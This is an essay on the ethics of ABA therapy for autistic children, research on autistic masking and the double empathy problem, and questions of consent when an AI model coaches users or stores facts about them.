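Wilkenfeld and McCarthy (2020), in *Ethical Concerns with Applied Behavior Analysis for Autism Spectrum "Disorder"*, argue that ABA wrongs autistic children in the way that conversion therapy wrongs gay children. They concede at the start that autism is a disability, that ABA changes the behaviour it sets out to change, and that parents may have the authority to choose it. Their argument relies on four standard principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. They mostly have in mind the intensive version of ABA that Lovaas designed.

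Their main example is Patient X, an imagined boy whom they put together from case reports and personal experience. He shakes his arms, obsesses over the result of every professional wrestling match and has trouble with language. He has stopped going to school because it overloads his senses, and group meals terrify him because he can't shut out the sound of chewing. A therapist could therefore target his stimming, his special interest, his social skills or his developmental skills. A fifth kind of target is immediate danger, and their example is a girl, Patient Y, who has pica, which means she tries to eat things that aren't food.

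The main argument runs as follows:

1. Young children have autonomy interests.
2. Those interests count even when someone else has the authority to decide.
3. If ABA works, it changes either the child's underlying desires and values (deep change) or only the child's conduct (superficial change).
4. Coerced deep change closes off ways in which the child could have formed an identity.
5. Coerced superficial change makes the child act against desires that are still there.
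6. So ABA violates the child's autonomy either way.

The interests in premise 1 are modest. Children have an interest in acting on their desires without interference, and in being free to turn early likings into lasting passions. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy cite research in which most 23-month-olds showed some sense of themselves as subjects of experience, and 18-month-olds recognised that other people's desires differed from their own. They add that children who can rarely act on their desires find it harder to set and pursue goals later. So even a reader who doubts that toddlers have any autonomy has a reason to protect their freedom to act on their desires.

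Premise 2 separates autonomy from authority to decide, which is the right to settle what happens. People often have that right because their autonomy deserves respect, but a person's autonomy still matters when someone else holds the right. A daughter may have legal authority over where her father with dementia lives, but his lifelong hatred of shared bedrooms is still a reason not to put him in one. Likewise, parents may be entitled to decide about their child's therapy and still decide wrongly if they ignore what it does to the child's own desires.

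A thought experiment supports premise 4. Suppose a pill could make a gay adolescent straight at once, with no side effects. It would replace all his attractions to his own sex with attractions to the other, so he wouldn't be forced to act against his inclinations. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy hold that prescribing the pill would still violate his autonomy, because orientation affects a person's relationships, experiences and pleasures, and the pill would replace the attitudes behind all of them. By the same reasoning, ABA would violate an autistic child's autonomy if it really removed the desires behind the child's stimming or love of wrestling.

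If therapy leaves the desires in place, it resembles therapy that leads gay teenagers to marry someone of the opposite sex and start a family while they remain gay. Hardly anyone would defend that. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy consider this half of the dilemma the crux, partly because they have found no evidence that ABA changes anything deeper. Studies measure IQ, language and conduct. Adults who describe their inner experience tend to say that it didn't change. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy quote Max Sparrow, who wrote that training a child to hide reactions to painful noises and lights "doesn't make the pain go away".

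Stopping a movement can also interfere with how a person thinks and remembers. Leone-Gregory, in *The Neurodiversity Critique of Applied Behavior Analysis Therapy for Autistic Children*, quotes Julia Bascom, a former director of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, who remembered adults holding her hands down when she was six. Bascom wrote that her hands "tell me what I think, what I know, what I remember".

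But the dilemma doesn't cover everything a therapist might teach. When a boy learns to say "ball" or "stop", his conduct changes but his desires stay the same, and he can better act on them. Premise 5 doesn't apply, because his new conduct doesn't conflict with what he wants.

Wilkenfeld and McCarthy half accept this. Early on they list social skills among the questionable goals, but later they call going to school, enjoying group meals and using language reasonable ones. They then object to the method, which trains behaviour without enough attention to what the child thinks and feels. They would prefer adults to find out what scares the child about the potty or about talking. They also point out that many children who don't speak already communicate perfectly well.

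Both points are true of some children, but a boy whose mother understands his sounds may still be unable to tell a nurse where it hurts. In Baiden and colleagues' survey, more than 90% of autistic adults accepted better communication as a goal. The dilemma is a much stronger objection to programmes to stop stimming or discourage an interest.

Wilkenfeld and McCarthy describe the wrong as *pro tanto*, meaning it always counts against the therapy but something else could outweigh it. The only clear exception they allow is for danger, since no change in society would make it safe for Patient Y to eat whatever she picks up (pica). Even then, they require that the behaviour do the child serious harm in itself, that no less disruptive method be available, and that the therapist treat the pica and leave the rest of her autism alone.

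### Parenting, identity and later freedom

Parents change their children all the time. If they may push a lazy son to do his homework, it isn't obvious why they may not choose ABA for an autistic son. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy reply that laziness is, on some accounts, a moral failing and autism is not, and that it is reasonable to expect children not to be lazy. They also think that 25 to 40 hours of therapy a week would need an extreme justification even to cure laziness.

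The reply about moral failings proves little, since parents also insist on toothbrushing and swimming lessons, and resisting those isn't a moral failing. The number of hours is a better answer, but it makes the wrong a matter of degree, so an hour a week of practice at group meals might be no worse than piano lessons.

Wilkenfeld and McCarthy would also rather change the world than the child. If life is harder for people who are autistic, gay or Black, they write, we should eliminate the source of the burden. A parent who agrees still has to send their child to school in the world as it is. Thomas, who strongly opposes ABA, reports that some parents of Black autistic boys take a more complicated view of behaviour programmes, because police brutality can make their sons' behaviour a matter of life and death.

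The danger exception, as Wilkenfeld and McCarthy word it, doesn't cover these boys. It applies only to behaviour that is harmful in itself, and flapping one's hands in front of a police officer is dangerous only because of how the officer may react. The exception looks too narrow, because few people would tell parents to leave their son at risk of being killed out of respect for his autonomy. Teaching such a boy to keep his hands still when an officer stops him isn't normalization, because the goal is to keep him alive.

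Another problem with the pill example is that it concerns an adolescent, while most children in ABA are between three and five and have hardly any settled identity to violate. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy reply that many professional dancers began at two, and that a parent who had redirected one of them would have interfered with what became central to her life. This shows that early interference can matter a great deal, but it helps less in showing which interference is wrong. A parent who signs a two-year-old up for ballet also closes off other lives, and a girl steered toward football might have grown up with an identity that was just as much her own.

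Concern for a child's future autonomy can also be a reason for therapy. A boy who never learns to use the toilet, or to make strangers understand him, will have fewer choices at twenty than one who does. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy mention cases in which making a decision for someone may promote that person's autonomy. They call independence good but not overriding, since human beings are social animals. That answer is weak when the alternative is a life in which staff decide when the boy eats and washes, but it is better for arm-shaking, which limits his choices very little unless other people object to it.

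Finally, many autistic people don't regard autism as part of who they are. Leone-Gregory, who wants governments to abolish ABA as a violation of three human rights treaties, acknowledges that some autistic people say ABA let them become the functioning members of society they had always wanted to be. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy reply that their argument only requires a significant number of autistic people to identify with autism, because everyone should then at least have the option to do so. They also think autism doesn't have to be an identity itself, as long as it has a close causal connection to a person's identity.

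A causal connection to identity is too weak a condition, because severe asthma can shape how a child sees the world, and nobody thinks that treating it violates the child's identity. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy say that asthma contributes nothing to identity, but someone who spent years indoors watching other children play might disagree. It is also impossible to leave every option open, because while some adults wish therapists had left them alone, others may wish someone had helped them sooner.

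### How behaviour analysts reply

Nicolosi and Dillenburger reject the idea of a fixed self that therapy could damage. In their view people are always evolving, so teaching a person something new doesn't mean refusing to accept them. They treat "autism" as a summary label for certain behaviours and cite a saying in their field, "you are your behavior". If that were literally true, premise 5 would fail, because a person would have no self apart from their conduct for that conduct to conflict with.

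Wilkenfeld and McCarthy admit they are unlikely to persuade a radical behaviourist, who sees a person only as the place where genetic and environmental causes meet. But Sparrow's account is hard to reconcile with the saying. A child who no longer covers his ears but still finds the noise painful is worse off than a child who no longer finds it painful, even if a therapist's data sheet records the same behaviour for both.

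*In Defense of Applied Behavior Analysis and Evidence-Based Practice* makes the more modest claim that many common ABA methods already fit the values of the neurodiversity movement. These methods include finding out what a client likes, building choices into sessions and teaching people with little or no speech other ways to communicate. This partly answers the charge that ABA ignores what the client wants. The strength of the answer depends on whether the client's preferences affect the goals or only the choice of reward. For example, a boy who may pick between a biscuit and a toy train for sitting still has had no say in whether to sit still.

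Another reply draws on a dispute about language in schools. Behaviorist Book Club's *Applied Behavior Analysis and the Abolitionist Neurodiversity Critique* includes the abstract of a 2023 paper by Graber and Graber, who ask whether it is appropriate to teach autistic clients to behave as if they were neurotypical. They compare this with teaching a standard language to pupils who speak something else at home. TinyEYE's *Why Every Practitioner Needs to Rethink ABA*, a summary for therapists, gives the comparison in more detail. A teacher can treat African American Vernacular English as a mistake and try to replace it with Standard English, or can teach Standard English as an addition, so that pupils can switch between the two. Similarly, a therapist could teach an autistic client to switch between neurotypical and autistic behaviour depending on the situation.

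The same summary uses three invented thirteen-year-olds to show where the Grabers would draw lines. Avery self-injures, and preventing harm justifies intervening. Alex flaps at school in a way that interferes with learning, and according to the neurodiversity critique, the school should change the classroom before trying to change Alex. Ace flaps only at home, and intervening there may treat behaviour that needs no treatment as a disorder.

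The comparison with dialects helps separate adding an ability from taking one away. A pupil who learns Standard English can still talk to her grandmother as before. Teaching eye contact could work the same way if the child remained free to look away with friends and family. Reducing stimming is harder to describe as an addition, because a child who complies is only doing less of something.

Switching may also take much more effort in one case than in the other, since a fluent speaker of two dialects may change between them easily, while a person suppressing a reaction to pain has to keep suppressing it. Even for language, some scholars doubt that adding the standard dialect is harmless. Flores and Rosa argued in 2015 that a school that accepts the home dialect only at home still treats it as unfit for anything important, and that listeners may keep hearing racial-minority speakers as deficient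 however well they learn the standard.

### Mere difference and its critics

Much of the dispute depends on whether it is bad to be autistic, apart from how others behave. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends the mere-difference view of disability, most fully in *The Minority Body* (2016). On this view, a disability makes a person different from the majority but does not by itself make them worse off overall. Barnes accepts that a disability can be bad in particular respects and that disabled people miss some goods. But so do people with many other features, and a disability may also make other goods available. She confines her argument to physical disability. Others have extended the idea to autism, and TinyEYE's summary attributes it to the neurodiversity movement as a whole.

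Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu object that if being disabled is no worse than not being disabled, it is hard to explain why it would be wrong to disable a healthy baby. Barnes replies that imposing a drastic change on someone else can be wrong even if the result is no worse for them. That reply would also help Wilkenfeld and McCarthy, since it would apply equally to imposing a drastic change on an autistic child to make the child less autistic.

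Their own argument, however, doesn't need the mere-difference view. They appeal to justice and leave open whether autism is bad in itself. They argue that even philosophers who think disability is bad in itself often agree that the way to deal with stigma and exclusion isn't to "fix" the person who suffers them. Savulescu, for example, thinks parents choosing among embryos should avoid disability, but he doesn't think they should avoid a skin colour that attracts prejudice. ABA that aims at fitting in puts the whole burden of other people's prejudice on the autistic child. This is a good objection to eye-contact drills, but it has little to do with toilet training, since most of the benefits of being able to use a toilet would remain in a society without prejudice.

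Nicolosi and Dillenburger cite several parents of people with profound autism who say that the neurodiversity movement doesn't represent their children. They also quote Judy Singer, the sociologist usually credited with the idea of neurological diversity. Singer told the historian Amy Lutz in an interview that her thesis concerned only people with what was then called Asperger's syndrome, whose intelligence was normal or high, and that she couldn't speak for severe autism. In *Applied Behavior Analysis in the Crosshairs*, Lutz (2025) argues that attacks on ABA rest on an "intact mind" assumption, the belief that profoundly autistic people have typical intelligence however impaired they appear. She finds the same assumption behind opposition to group residences and to work programmes that pay below the minimum wage.

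If Lutz is right about a particular child, some arguments against therapy are weaker, because teaching that child to point at a picture of a cup doesn't suppress a fluent inner voice. But the autonomy interests in premise 1 require only that a child, whatever their intelligence, wants things and can come to care about some of them. A profoundly autistic child can do both.

The families' complaint also doesn't resolve the central problem of coercion, because people who can't object in words depend the most on others to notice when they refuse. But it does show that some people would lose much more than others from a ban on ABA. Nicolosi and Dillenburger doubt that the articulate adults who campaign against intensive therapy would need it themselves, while many people with profound autism don't learn basic skills unless someone teaches them explicitly.

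### The limits of the argument

Wilkenfeld and McCarthy restrict their argument to children, setting aside the case of consenting adults in a footnote as "an interesting issue." The restriction matters because premises 4 and 5 are about coerced change. Their pill example obscures this because they never say whether the adolescent wants the pill, yet they conclude that it "coercively modifies" his identity. That doesn't follow if he has asked for it freely. Whether a wish to change one's orientation can be free under heavy social pressure is a further question.

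In this argument, autonomy means having a perspective of one's own and being able to act on it. A person forms that perspective by endorsing some desires and rejecting others. An employee who thinks about how their emails come across, decides they would rather not upset people and practises a softer style is exercising autonomy. The new style may still feel unnatural, but the employee can weigh that drawback and give up the attempt. The argument gives an AI assistant no reason to refuse to help. The parent's eye-contact programme is different because the child has not agreed to it and is in no danger from looking away.

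Adults can be pressured too. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy describe American parents whose insurance or school pays for ABA and little else, and doubt that these parents choose it entirely voluntarily. So a parent's request may reflect a norm that the parent had little chance to reject.

Coercion of children comes in degrees. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy count some uses of reward as coercive, as well as punishment, such as giving a thirsty boy water only once he turns from wrestling to something else. They note that a child may experience even the withholding of a treat as a harm. They are much more comfortable with therapies that teach coping skills, such as taking deep breaths when a room gets too loud. A therapist who stops when the child refuses, and who doesn't hold back food, comfort or affection as a reward, coerces far less than Lovaas did, so the argument against that therapist is weaker.

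## Masking: what fitting in gains and costs

Many autistic adults keep their hands still and force themselves to make eye contact, although no therapist has ever told them to. They are masking, which means hiding or compensating for autistic traits to pass as non-autistic. Researchers usually call this camouflaging. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy's argument about coerced children doesn't apply to these adults, because they do it to themselves. Masking could still be bad for them, and an assistant that helps an autistic job applicant practise small talk may be helping her to mask.

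### How researchers measure masking

Masking is usually measured with the Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire (CAT-Q). Hull, Mandy and colleagues based it largely on autistic adults' descriptions of how they mask (*Development and Validation of the Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire (CAT-Q)*, 2018). People rate 25 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals run from 25 to 175. The statements fall into three groups, one of which is also called "masking", in a narrower sense.

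| Part | What it covers | Sample statement | Autistic average | Non-autistic average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Working around social difficulties | "I have developed a script to follow in social situations" | 4.42 | 2.89 |
| Masking (narrow sense) | Hiding autistic traits or presenting a non-autistic persona | "I monitor my body language or facial expressions so that I appear relaxed" | 4.55 | 4.29 |
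| Assimilation | Trying to fit in while uncomfortable | "In social situations, I feel like I'm 'performing' rather than being myself" | 5.29 | 3.32 |

The averages are per statement and come from 200 autistic and 202 non-autistic people. Non-autistic people monitor their own faces and posture nearly as much as autistic people do. The gap is widest for assimilation, the sense of putting on an act.

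*Masking Is Life* (Miller, Rees and Pearson, 2021) found a similar overlap in a survey of 144 autistic people, 49 people who were neurodivergent in other ways and 45 neurotypical people. All three groups described copying others, getting exhausted and losing touch with who they really were. Suppressing reactions to sensations seemed more specific to the autistic respondents, and so did masking that led to suicidal thoughts.

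The CAT-Q measures attempts to mask, whether or not they work. Someone who rehearses jokes and gets only blank looks can score as high as someone whose colleagues have never suspected anything. Some statements in the assimilation part are about avoiding people or finding that conversation doesn't flow. Among the autistic people in Hull and colleagues' study, assimilation scores correlated at 0.72 with a measure of autistic traits. A high assimilation score may therefore show that a person finds company difficult, not that they are hiding anything.

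### Why people mask

Autistic people mask to keep a job, finish their education, make friends, or avoid rejection and bullying, according to the research that van der Putten, Mol and colleagues (2025) review in *Camouflaging in autism*. In *Does Camouflaging Cause Reduced Quality of Life?*, Lundin Remnélius, Neufeld and colleagues (2024) cite autistic people who say that masking helped them get a job or develop friendships.

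How much a person masks also depends on who they are with. In the thesis *An analysis of the social aspects of camouflaging in Autism*, 15 autistic adults described what affected their masking, including how safe they felt, how well they fitted with the other person and what the situation demanded.

Even successful masking can cause problems. *A meta-ethnography of autistic people's experiences of social camouflaging* (Field and Williams, 2024) combined 13 studies of autistic people's accounts. The strategies that seemed successful took a lot of self-monitoring and mental effort, or had become habits, and they seemed to affect mental health more. Masking well can also hide a need for help. Hull and colleagues mention autistic adults whose clinicians told them they couldn't be autistic because they made eye contact.

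### Does masking cause distress?

People who mask more tend to have worse mental health. *The relationship between autistic camouflaging and mental health* (Hodge and Meltzoff, 2026) is the broadest survey of the evidence, covering 48 studies, more than 80% of them published after 2020. Higher masking scores went with more depression in 20 of the 24 studies that looked at it, more anxiety in 18 of 21, and more stress in 8 of 9. All four studies of burnout also found a link, though partly by definition, since some researchers count fatigue from masking as part of autistic burnout.

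Most of the links between masking and mental health difficulties are small or moderate. Among autistic people in Hull and colleagues' study, the correlation between masking and depression was 0.28, so masking scores account for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in depression scores. The correlation with anxiety was 0.35. *The relationship between camouflaging and mental health*, a study of autistic adults in the Netherlands, found a correlation of 0.45 between masking and overall mental health difficulties.

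Gesi, Pisani and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship Between Camouflaging and Lifetime Depression*, interviewed 65 autistic patients at a clinic in Milan instead of relying on a depression questionnaire. After adjusting for age, sex and autistic traits, they found that patients who scored ten points higher on the CAT-Q, a measure of camouflaging, had about 1.7 times the odds of ever having been depressed.

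There is less evidence on suicidality. Lundin Remnélius and colleagues describe a study of non-autistic young adults, *Is Camouflaging Autistic Traits Associated with Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviours?*, which found an indirect link between masking and suicidality. Participants who masked more felt more alone and cut off from others, and that feeling was associated with suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

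None of these studies can show that masking makes people ill. Depressed people may mask because they think little of themselves, and bullying or more pronounced autistic traits could cause both masking and depression. *Is social camouflaging associated with anxiety and depression in autistic adults?* found that masking added only slightly to how well autistic traits and age predicted anxiety and depression.

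Van der Putten and colleagues tested whether masking leads to mental health difficulties or follows from them. They gave questionnaires to 332 autistic adults aged 30 to 84, then repeated them about two years later. Those who masked most started with more difficulties, but these decreased slightly over the two years, while difficulties increased among people who masked little. This is the opposite of what we would expect if masking wears people down. The effect was tiny, raising the share of variation the model explained from 18.5% to 19.2%, and it did not appear for depression or anxiety taken separately. People who began with more difficulties did not go on to mask more overall.

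One autistic adviser to the project offered an explanation from experience, writing that masking took a heavy toll but that "this balancing act gives me enough". In this view, masking is tiring but spares people some of the hostility they would otherwise meet. Another possibility is that people who start with unusually bad scores tend to move back toward the average whatever they do. When the team adjusted for starting scores, the effect shrank by about a third.

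The study is better evidence about middle age than about youth. Participants were 52 on average and may have been masking for decades. Their average score only fell from 98.6 to 97.4, so there was little change to study. If masking had harmed them at fifteen, this study would not have detected it. Almost all of them answered the first questionnaires before the pandemic and the second during it, when many people had less company and so less need to mask.

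Lundin Remnélius and colleagues took another approach and compared twins. Their sample was 70 same-sex pairs aged 10 to 41, of whom 42 pairs were identical. Identical twins share their genes and usually their upbringing, so these influences cancel out when one twin's answers are subtracted from the other's:

$$Q_1 - Q_2 = \beta\,(M_1 - M_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

Here *Q* is quality of life on a scale from 8 to 40, *M* is the CAT-Q score, and *e* is whatever affects only one twin. For identical pairs, β was −0.07, so if one twin scored 20 points higher on masking, that twin's quality of life was on average 1.4 points lower. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 0.2 to 2.8 points, and a difference of 0.2 hardly matters.

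Shared genes and a shared home therefore can't fully explain the link between masking and lower quality of life. But bullying that only one twin suffered might lead that twin both to mask more and to enjoy life less. A low quality of life might also come first and cause the masking. Only 22 of the 140 twins were autistic, so the result is largely about people who aren't.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because one compares people at a single point in time and the other follows changes over time. Together they leave it quite possible that masking does some harm, but they give no good reason to think that a fifty-year-old autistic adult who keeps masking will steadily get worse. Accounts from autistic people suggest that anxiety prompts people to mask and that masking then makes them more anxious. Hodge and Meltzoff conclude that anyone who works with autistic people should be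 careful about encouraging masking, particularly assimilation.

Critics of ABA suspect that it trains children to mask. Only one study in the review compared masking in autistic people who had been through ABA and those who hadn't, and it found no difference. The review also reports that people who masked in some settings but not others were slightly more stressed than people who seldom masked anywhere. This bears on the hope that autistic people could switch between two styles of behaviour, as some pupils switch between dialects, though people with stressful jobs may simply have more reason to switch.

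### Is the misunderstanding mutual?

In 2012 Damian Milton argued that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, which he called the double empathy problem. He was challenging the assumption that their conversations go wrong because autistic people lack social skills, which would justify expecting autistic people to do the adapting. *NeuroBridge* gives the example of someone who hears "Can you open the window?" and answers "Yes". That person has missed a request, but a listener who takes the answer for rudeness has also made a mistake.

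Non-autistic people also misread autistic people. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) summarises studies in which non-autistic people had trouble reading autistic people's facial expressions and overestimated how self-centred autistic people are. In one study, non-autistic people reported having been helpful to autistic people when there was no sign that they had been. Research on first impressions finds that non-autistic people quickly judge autistic people negatively because of how they come across, and are then less willing to interact with them. This research shows that both sides misread each other, but not that they do so equally often.

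Researchers can also test the thesis. If the trouble comes from a mismatch, two autistic people should communicate about as well as two non-autistic people, and mixed pairs should do worse. Crompton and colleagues tested this in 2020 with a version of the children's game Telephone. An experimenter told a story to one person, who retold it to the next, and so on down a chain, and the researchers counted how many details survived at each step. *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions* reports that 72 adults took part, with 24 in all-autistic chains, 24 in all-non-autistic chains and 24 in chains that were half and half.

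As predicted, chains of autistic people kept as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost details faster. People also felt more rapport when they and their partner were both autistic or both non-autistic. The experiment became influential, but its 72 participants formed only nine chains of eight.

The 2025 follow-up had 311 participants in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, and the journal had accepted the plan before the team collected any data. Each chain had six people and passed on a factual passage as well as a story. This time mixed chains did no worse than the others. The data favoured a model that ignored the type of chain, by about 8 to 1 for the story and 125 to 1 for the factual passage. Autistic chains lost details of the story slightly faster than non-autistic chains did, which nobody had predicted. The statistical evidence for this difference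 was weak, and it didn't appear with the factual passage.

Rapport didn't follow the original pattern either. On a 0-to-500 scale, people telling the story in non-autistic chains rated their rapport about 36 points higher than those in mixed chains and about 33 points higher than those in autistic chains. If people simply preferred their own group, ratings in autistic chains would have been higher too.

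Crompton and colleagues think the new sample's greater variety in age, ethnicity and other respects may have hidden any effect of autism. They also suggest that their younger participants may have masked more, which would have helped the mixed chains. That is possible, but they didn't measure masking. Retelling a passage is also much easier than a real conversation, where people interrupt, hint and change the subject.

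The larger study is the better guide, and it weakens the claim that a mismatch by itself stops information getting across. It also counts against the older view that autistic people are poor at passing on information, since their chains did about as well as the others. That leaves the double empathy problem mostly about how people judge and feel about each other, which can matter more than accuracy when one of them is deciding whether to hire the other. All the participants could speak and their average IQs were high, so the results provide little evidence about autistic people with no speech.

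### Tools that coach the majority

If both sides misread each other, an assistant could coach the non-autistic side. *NeuroBridge* does this through a chat with a computer-generated character who is direct and takes words literally. The user types a message, and a language model turns it into three versions with roughly the same meaning, such as "What methods can be used to speed this up?" and "Is there a way to speed this up?" The user picks one. If it is ambiguous, the character asks what the user meant, and the program explains how the message could be misread and suggests a clearer one. Other rounds cover figures of speech, emojis, and blunt replies from the character that a user might take as rude.

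Three autistic students advised on the prototype's design, and 12 neurotypical people from a university tried it. On a seven-point agreement scale, they gave an average of 5.8 to the statement that it had helped them recognise differences in communication, and 6.4 to the statement that autism can be seen as a social difference that others need to understand. They also gave 5.3 to the statement that social skills training can benefit autistic people, so they hadn't concluded that only the majority should adapt. The study had no comparison group, and people tend to rate a prototype generously when its makers are present.

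The interview results were less favorable. One participant came away thinking the character's comprehension was "a bit below average", a stereotype the tool was meant to weaken. Some became defensive in the rounds on bluntness. One complained that the feedback took away their agency and gave in to the character's whims. Several others thought the supposedly blunt messages were merely factual. Bluntness evidently depends on the reader, which matters when an employee asks an assistant to soften an email.

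Tang, Mo and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *NeuroWise*, randomly assigning 30 neurotypical adults to one of two versions of a program. Both versions simulated Alex, an autistic person who has pizza every Friday. The user comes home with strong-smelling Thai food and has to deal with Alex's distress. Half of the participants just chatted with Alex. The others also saw a bar showing Alex's stress level, explanations of what Alex might be feeling whenever the stress rose, and suggestions for what to say next.

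Participants rated two statements before and after to measure how much they blamed autistic people for communication breakdowns. Blame fell by 0.63 points on a seven-point scale with the extra help and rose by 0.30 without it, a statistically significant difference. Participants with the extra help also finished in fewer messages (a median of 8 against 11), and Alex ended up no more stressed.

The rise in the other group suggests that simply exposing people to a difficult conversation may not make them more understanding. But this rests on only 15 people per group and two survey statements, and the team measured attitudes only right after a 20-minute session. Nobody has yet checked whether either tool makes conversation easier for an actual autistic person.

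These tools also teach norms. The designers wrote rules that lower Alex's stress when the user validates Alex's feelings or offers options, so a user who learns to lower it has learnt what the designers think autistic people want. Some autistic people would prefer to be left alone with the menu. Coaching the majority shares the work of adapting more fairly, but somebody still has to decide what good communication is.

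### The applicant who wants to practise small talk

A job applicant can't change what her interviewer expects, so she asks an assistant to help her practise small talk. She hasn't said whether she is autistic, and the assistant doesn't need to know before it agrees to help.

If the interviewer is not autistic and she is, the research on first impressions suggests he may judge her early and by her manner. Having a few sentences ready for the walk from reception could stop an awkward silence from counting against her. But the studies of masking rely on people's own accounts of what it has done for them, not on counts of job offers, so the assistant can't promise that practice will get her the job.

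How much it harms her may depend on what she practises. Preparing topics and questions is compensation, which had weak links with poor mental health in Hull and colleagues' autistic sample. It correlated at 0.18 with depression, 0.25 with anxiety and practically zero with general wellbeing. Feeling that she is pretending to be someone else is part of assimilation, which correlated at 0.35 with depression, 0.41 with anxiety and −0.37 with wellbeing. The questionnaire's wording may explain part of this difference, since most assimilation statements are about feelings and most of the others are about actions.

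Even so, the difference suggests how to coach her. Hodge and Meltzoff recommend that social skills programmes teach people how to open a conversation but also tell them not to fake an interest to be liked. If the applicant spent her weekend repairing a radio, the assistant can help her say so in two sentences and follow with a question, without inventing a love of football for her. If she finds eye contact painful but worries about seeming evasive, it can mention that some autistic people look at the space between the other person's eyes. This is a form of masking, but she may well think it worthwhile for half an hour.

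Masking through a single interview is also very different from masking for years. In several of the studies Hodge and Meltzoff reviewed, participants blamed their worst problems on masking for long periods. The larger risk for the applicant is getting the job through a performance she then has to repeat every day. The assistant could ask how much of the work involves chatting to strangers, which she may want to know before she accepts an offer.

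She may also ask whether to tell the interviewer that she is autistic. In the 2025 chain experiment, people who knew whether their partners were autistic reported slightly more rapport. For listeners, the gain was about 20 points out of 500. Other research has found that non-autistic people form better impressions of autistic people when they know the diagnosis. But nobody in the chain experiment was deciding whom to hire, and many autistic adults don't disclose their diagnosis because they fear discrimination. An honest answer would explain both the possible benefit and the risk, and leave the decision to her.

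If she asks whether masking is bad for her, the assistant can say that people who mask a lot tend to be more anxious and depressed, and that researchers don't yet know how much of this comes from masking. It would be untrue to tell her that rehearsing will damage her health or that she only has to be herself. If she hasn't asked, she probably doesn't want to hear about mental health risks the evening before an interview.

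The assistant should also be modest about how accurately it plays the interviewer. Most of *NeuroBridge*'s participants, including some who knew little about autism, believed that its portrayal of autism was accurate. An anxious applicant might be just as ready to believe a simulated interviewer who finds her cold. Feedback is easier for her to judge if it describes a likely effect and gives the reason. If the assistant says, "You answered in one word, so he may think you don't want to chat," she can check this against her own experience and decide whether to answer differently. She would learn only that she had fallen short of a majority norm if it said, "That didn't sound natural."

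## Consent: what it requires when an assistant coaches

The applicant asked for the rehearsal herself, but coaching may change her in ways she didn't agree to. When she pastes in a thank-you note and asks for a smoother version, she agrees to one edit. If she does this every day for a year, she may start to write that way on her own, and nobody will have asked her whether she wanted to.

### What valid consent requires

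Research ethics usually breaks consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, the three parts listed in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026). *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) adds that people must communicate their consent and meet legal criteria such as a minimum age. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also lets people withdraw consent at any time. Ethicists and lawmakers developed these conditions for experiments and personal data, but each has a counterpart in a chat with an assistant.

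A user who asks for one edit can check it only by reading the original and the new version closely. In the experiment on student essays, even a grammar edit changed one student's conclusion. Someone who skims the result and presses send hasn't meaningfully agreed to a change like that. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* describes a standard that requires whoever seeks consent to be able to show that the other person understood the important terms, though not every clause. An assistant could come close to this by adding one line under the draft: "I also took out your deadline, because it sounded like an ultimatum."

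Capacity means being able to understand and weigh the decision at hand. It depends on the decision, so a man with an intellectual disability may be able to decide how to greet a neighbour but not whether to take out a loan. An assistant has only the text to go on, and a twelve-year-old who writes well can pass for an adult. This matters little when someone wants help softening an email, but it matters more when a child wants help to stop eating lunch with the "weird" kids.

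Consent to coaching can be less voluntary than it looks. Any user can close the window, and the assistant has little power to force anyone, but most of the pressure to change comes from employers, schools and families.

Consent is hard to withdraw fully because the applicant can stop asking for smoother drafts at any time, but stopping doesn't undo a habit she has already picked up. An assistant can reduce the problem by marking the two sentences that might put a reader off and letting her rewrite them, so that she still practises choosing her own words. Whether she could agree in advance to having her wishes changed is a separate question.

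Consent to one edit doesn't cover a standing change of style. If an assistant stores a note that a user likes a warmer tone, it needs her consent again before it softens every later draft, including a complaint to her landlord.

### Affirmative consent and an assistant that remembers

In *Yes* (2021), Im, Dimond and colleagues worked out in more detail what such a yes involves and applied it to social media. They took the idea of affirmative consent from feminist campaigns against sexual assault. Affirmative consent requires whoever wants something to get a yes first, whereas the older slogan, "no means no", left it to women to refuse. Antioch College in the United States wrote affirmative consent into its rules in 1991. Other researchers have since extended the idea to voice assistants, in *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023), and to data from mental health apps, in *Advancing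 a Consent-Forward Paradigm for Digital Mental Health Data* (2024).

Imagine a programmer who asks an assistant how to cope with noise in an open-plan office and mentions that he is autistic. The assistant has a memory feature and stores the fact. Two months later he asks whether to join his colleagues for drinks after a long day, and it advises him to go home and rest. Without the stored note it would have told him to go. This is an invented case, but Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, found that disclosing autism does push models' advice toward avoiding social events. Im and colleagues' five properties show what went wrong:

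- **Voluntary.** Consent must be freely given and enthusiastic, and the default is no. He offered the fact freely, but nobody asked him whether to keep it.
- **Informed.** He needs correct information in a form he can use. He doesn't know that the note changed the answer, so he can't allow for it.
- **Revertible.** He must be able to change his mind at any time. He can delete the note if he finds it, but the assistant may have stored other notes based on it, such as "prefers quiet evenings". Im and colleagues describe a similar problem on Twitter, where replies to a deleted post stayed up and could give away what it had said.
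- **Specific.** A yes to one thing is not a yes to the next. He disclosed his autism to get advice about noise, not about parties. In the same way, a woman who sends her partner an intimate photo hasn't agreed to its publication.
- **Unburdensome.** Consent must not cost so much effort that people say yes when they would rather say no. If he has to search through menus or start every question with "ignore that I'm autistic", he will probably give up.

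Requiring enthusiasm makes sense for sex but not for coaching. People consent to dental work without looking forward to it, and the applicant may dread her small-talk practice and still be right to want it. Im and colleagues also expect their framework to work best for interactions between people. An assistant isn't a person, but people at the company that built it decided what it would remember and when it would use those memories, so they are the ones who should ask for the programmer's consent.

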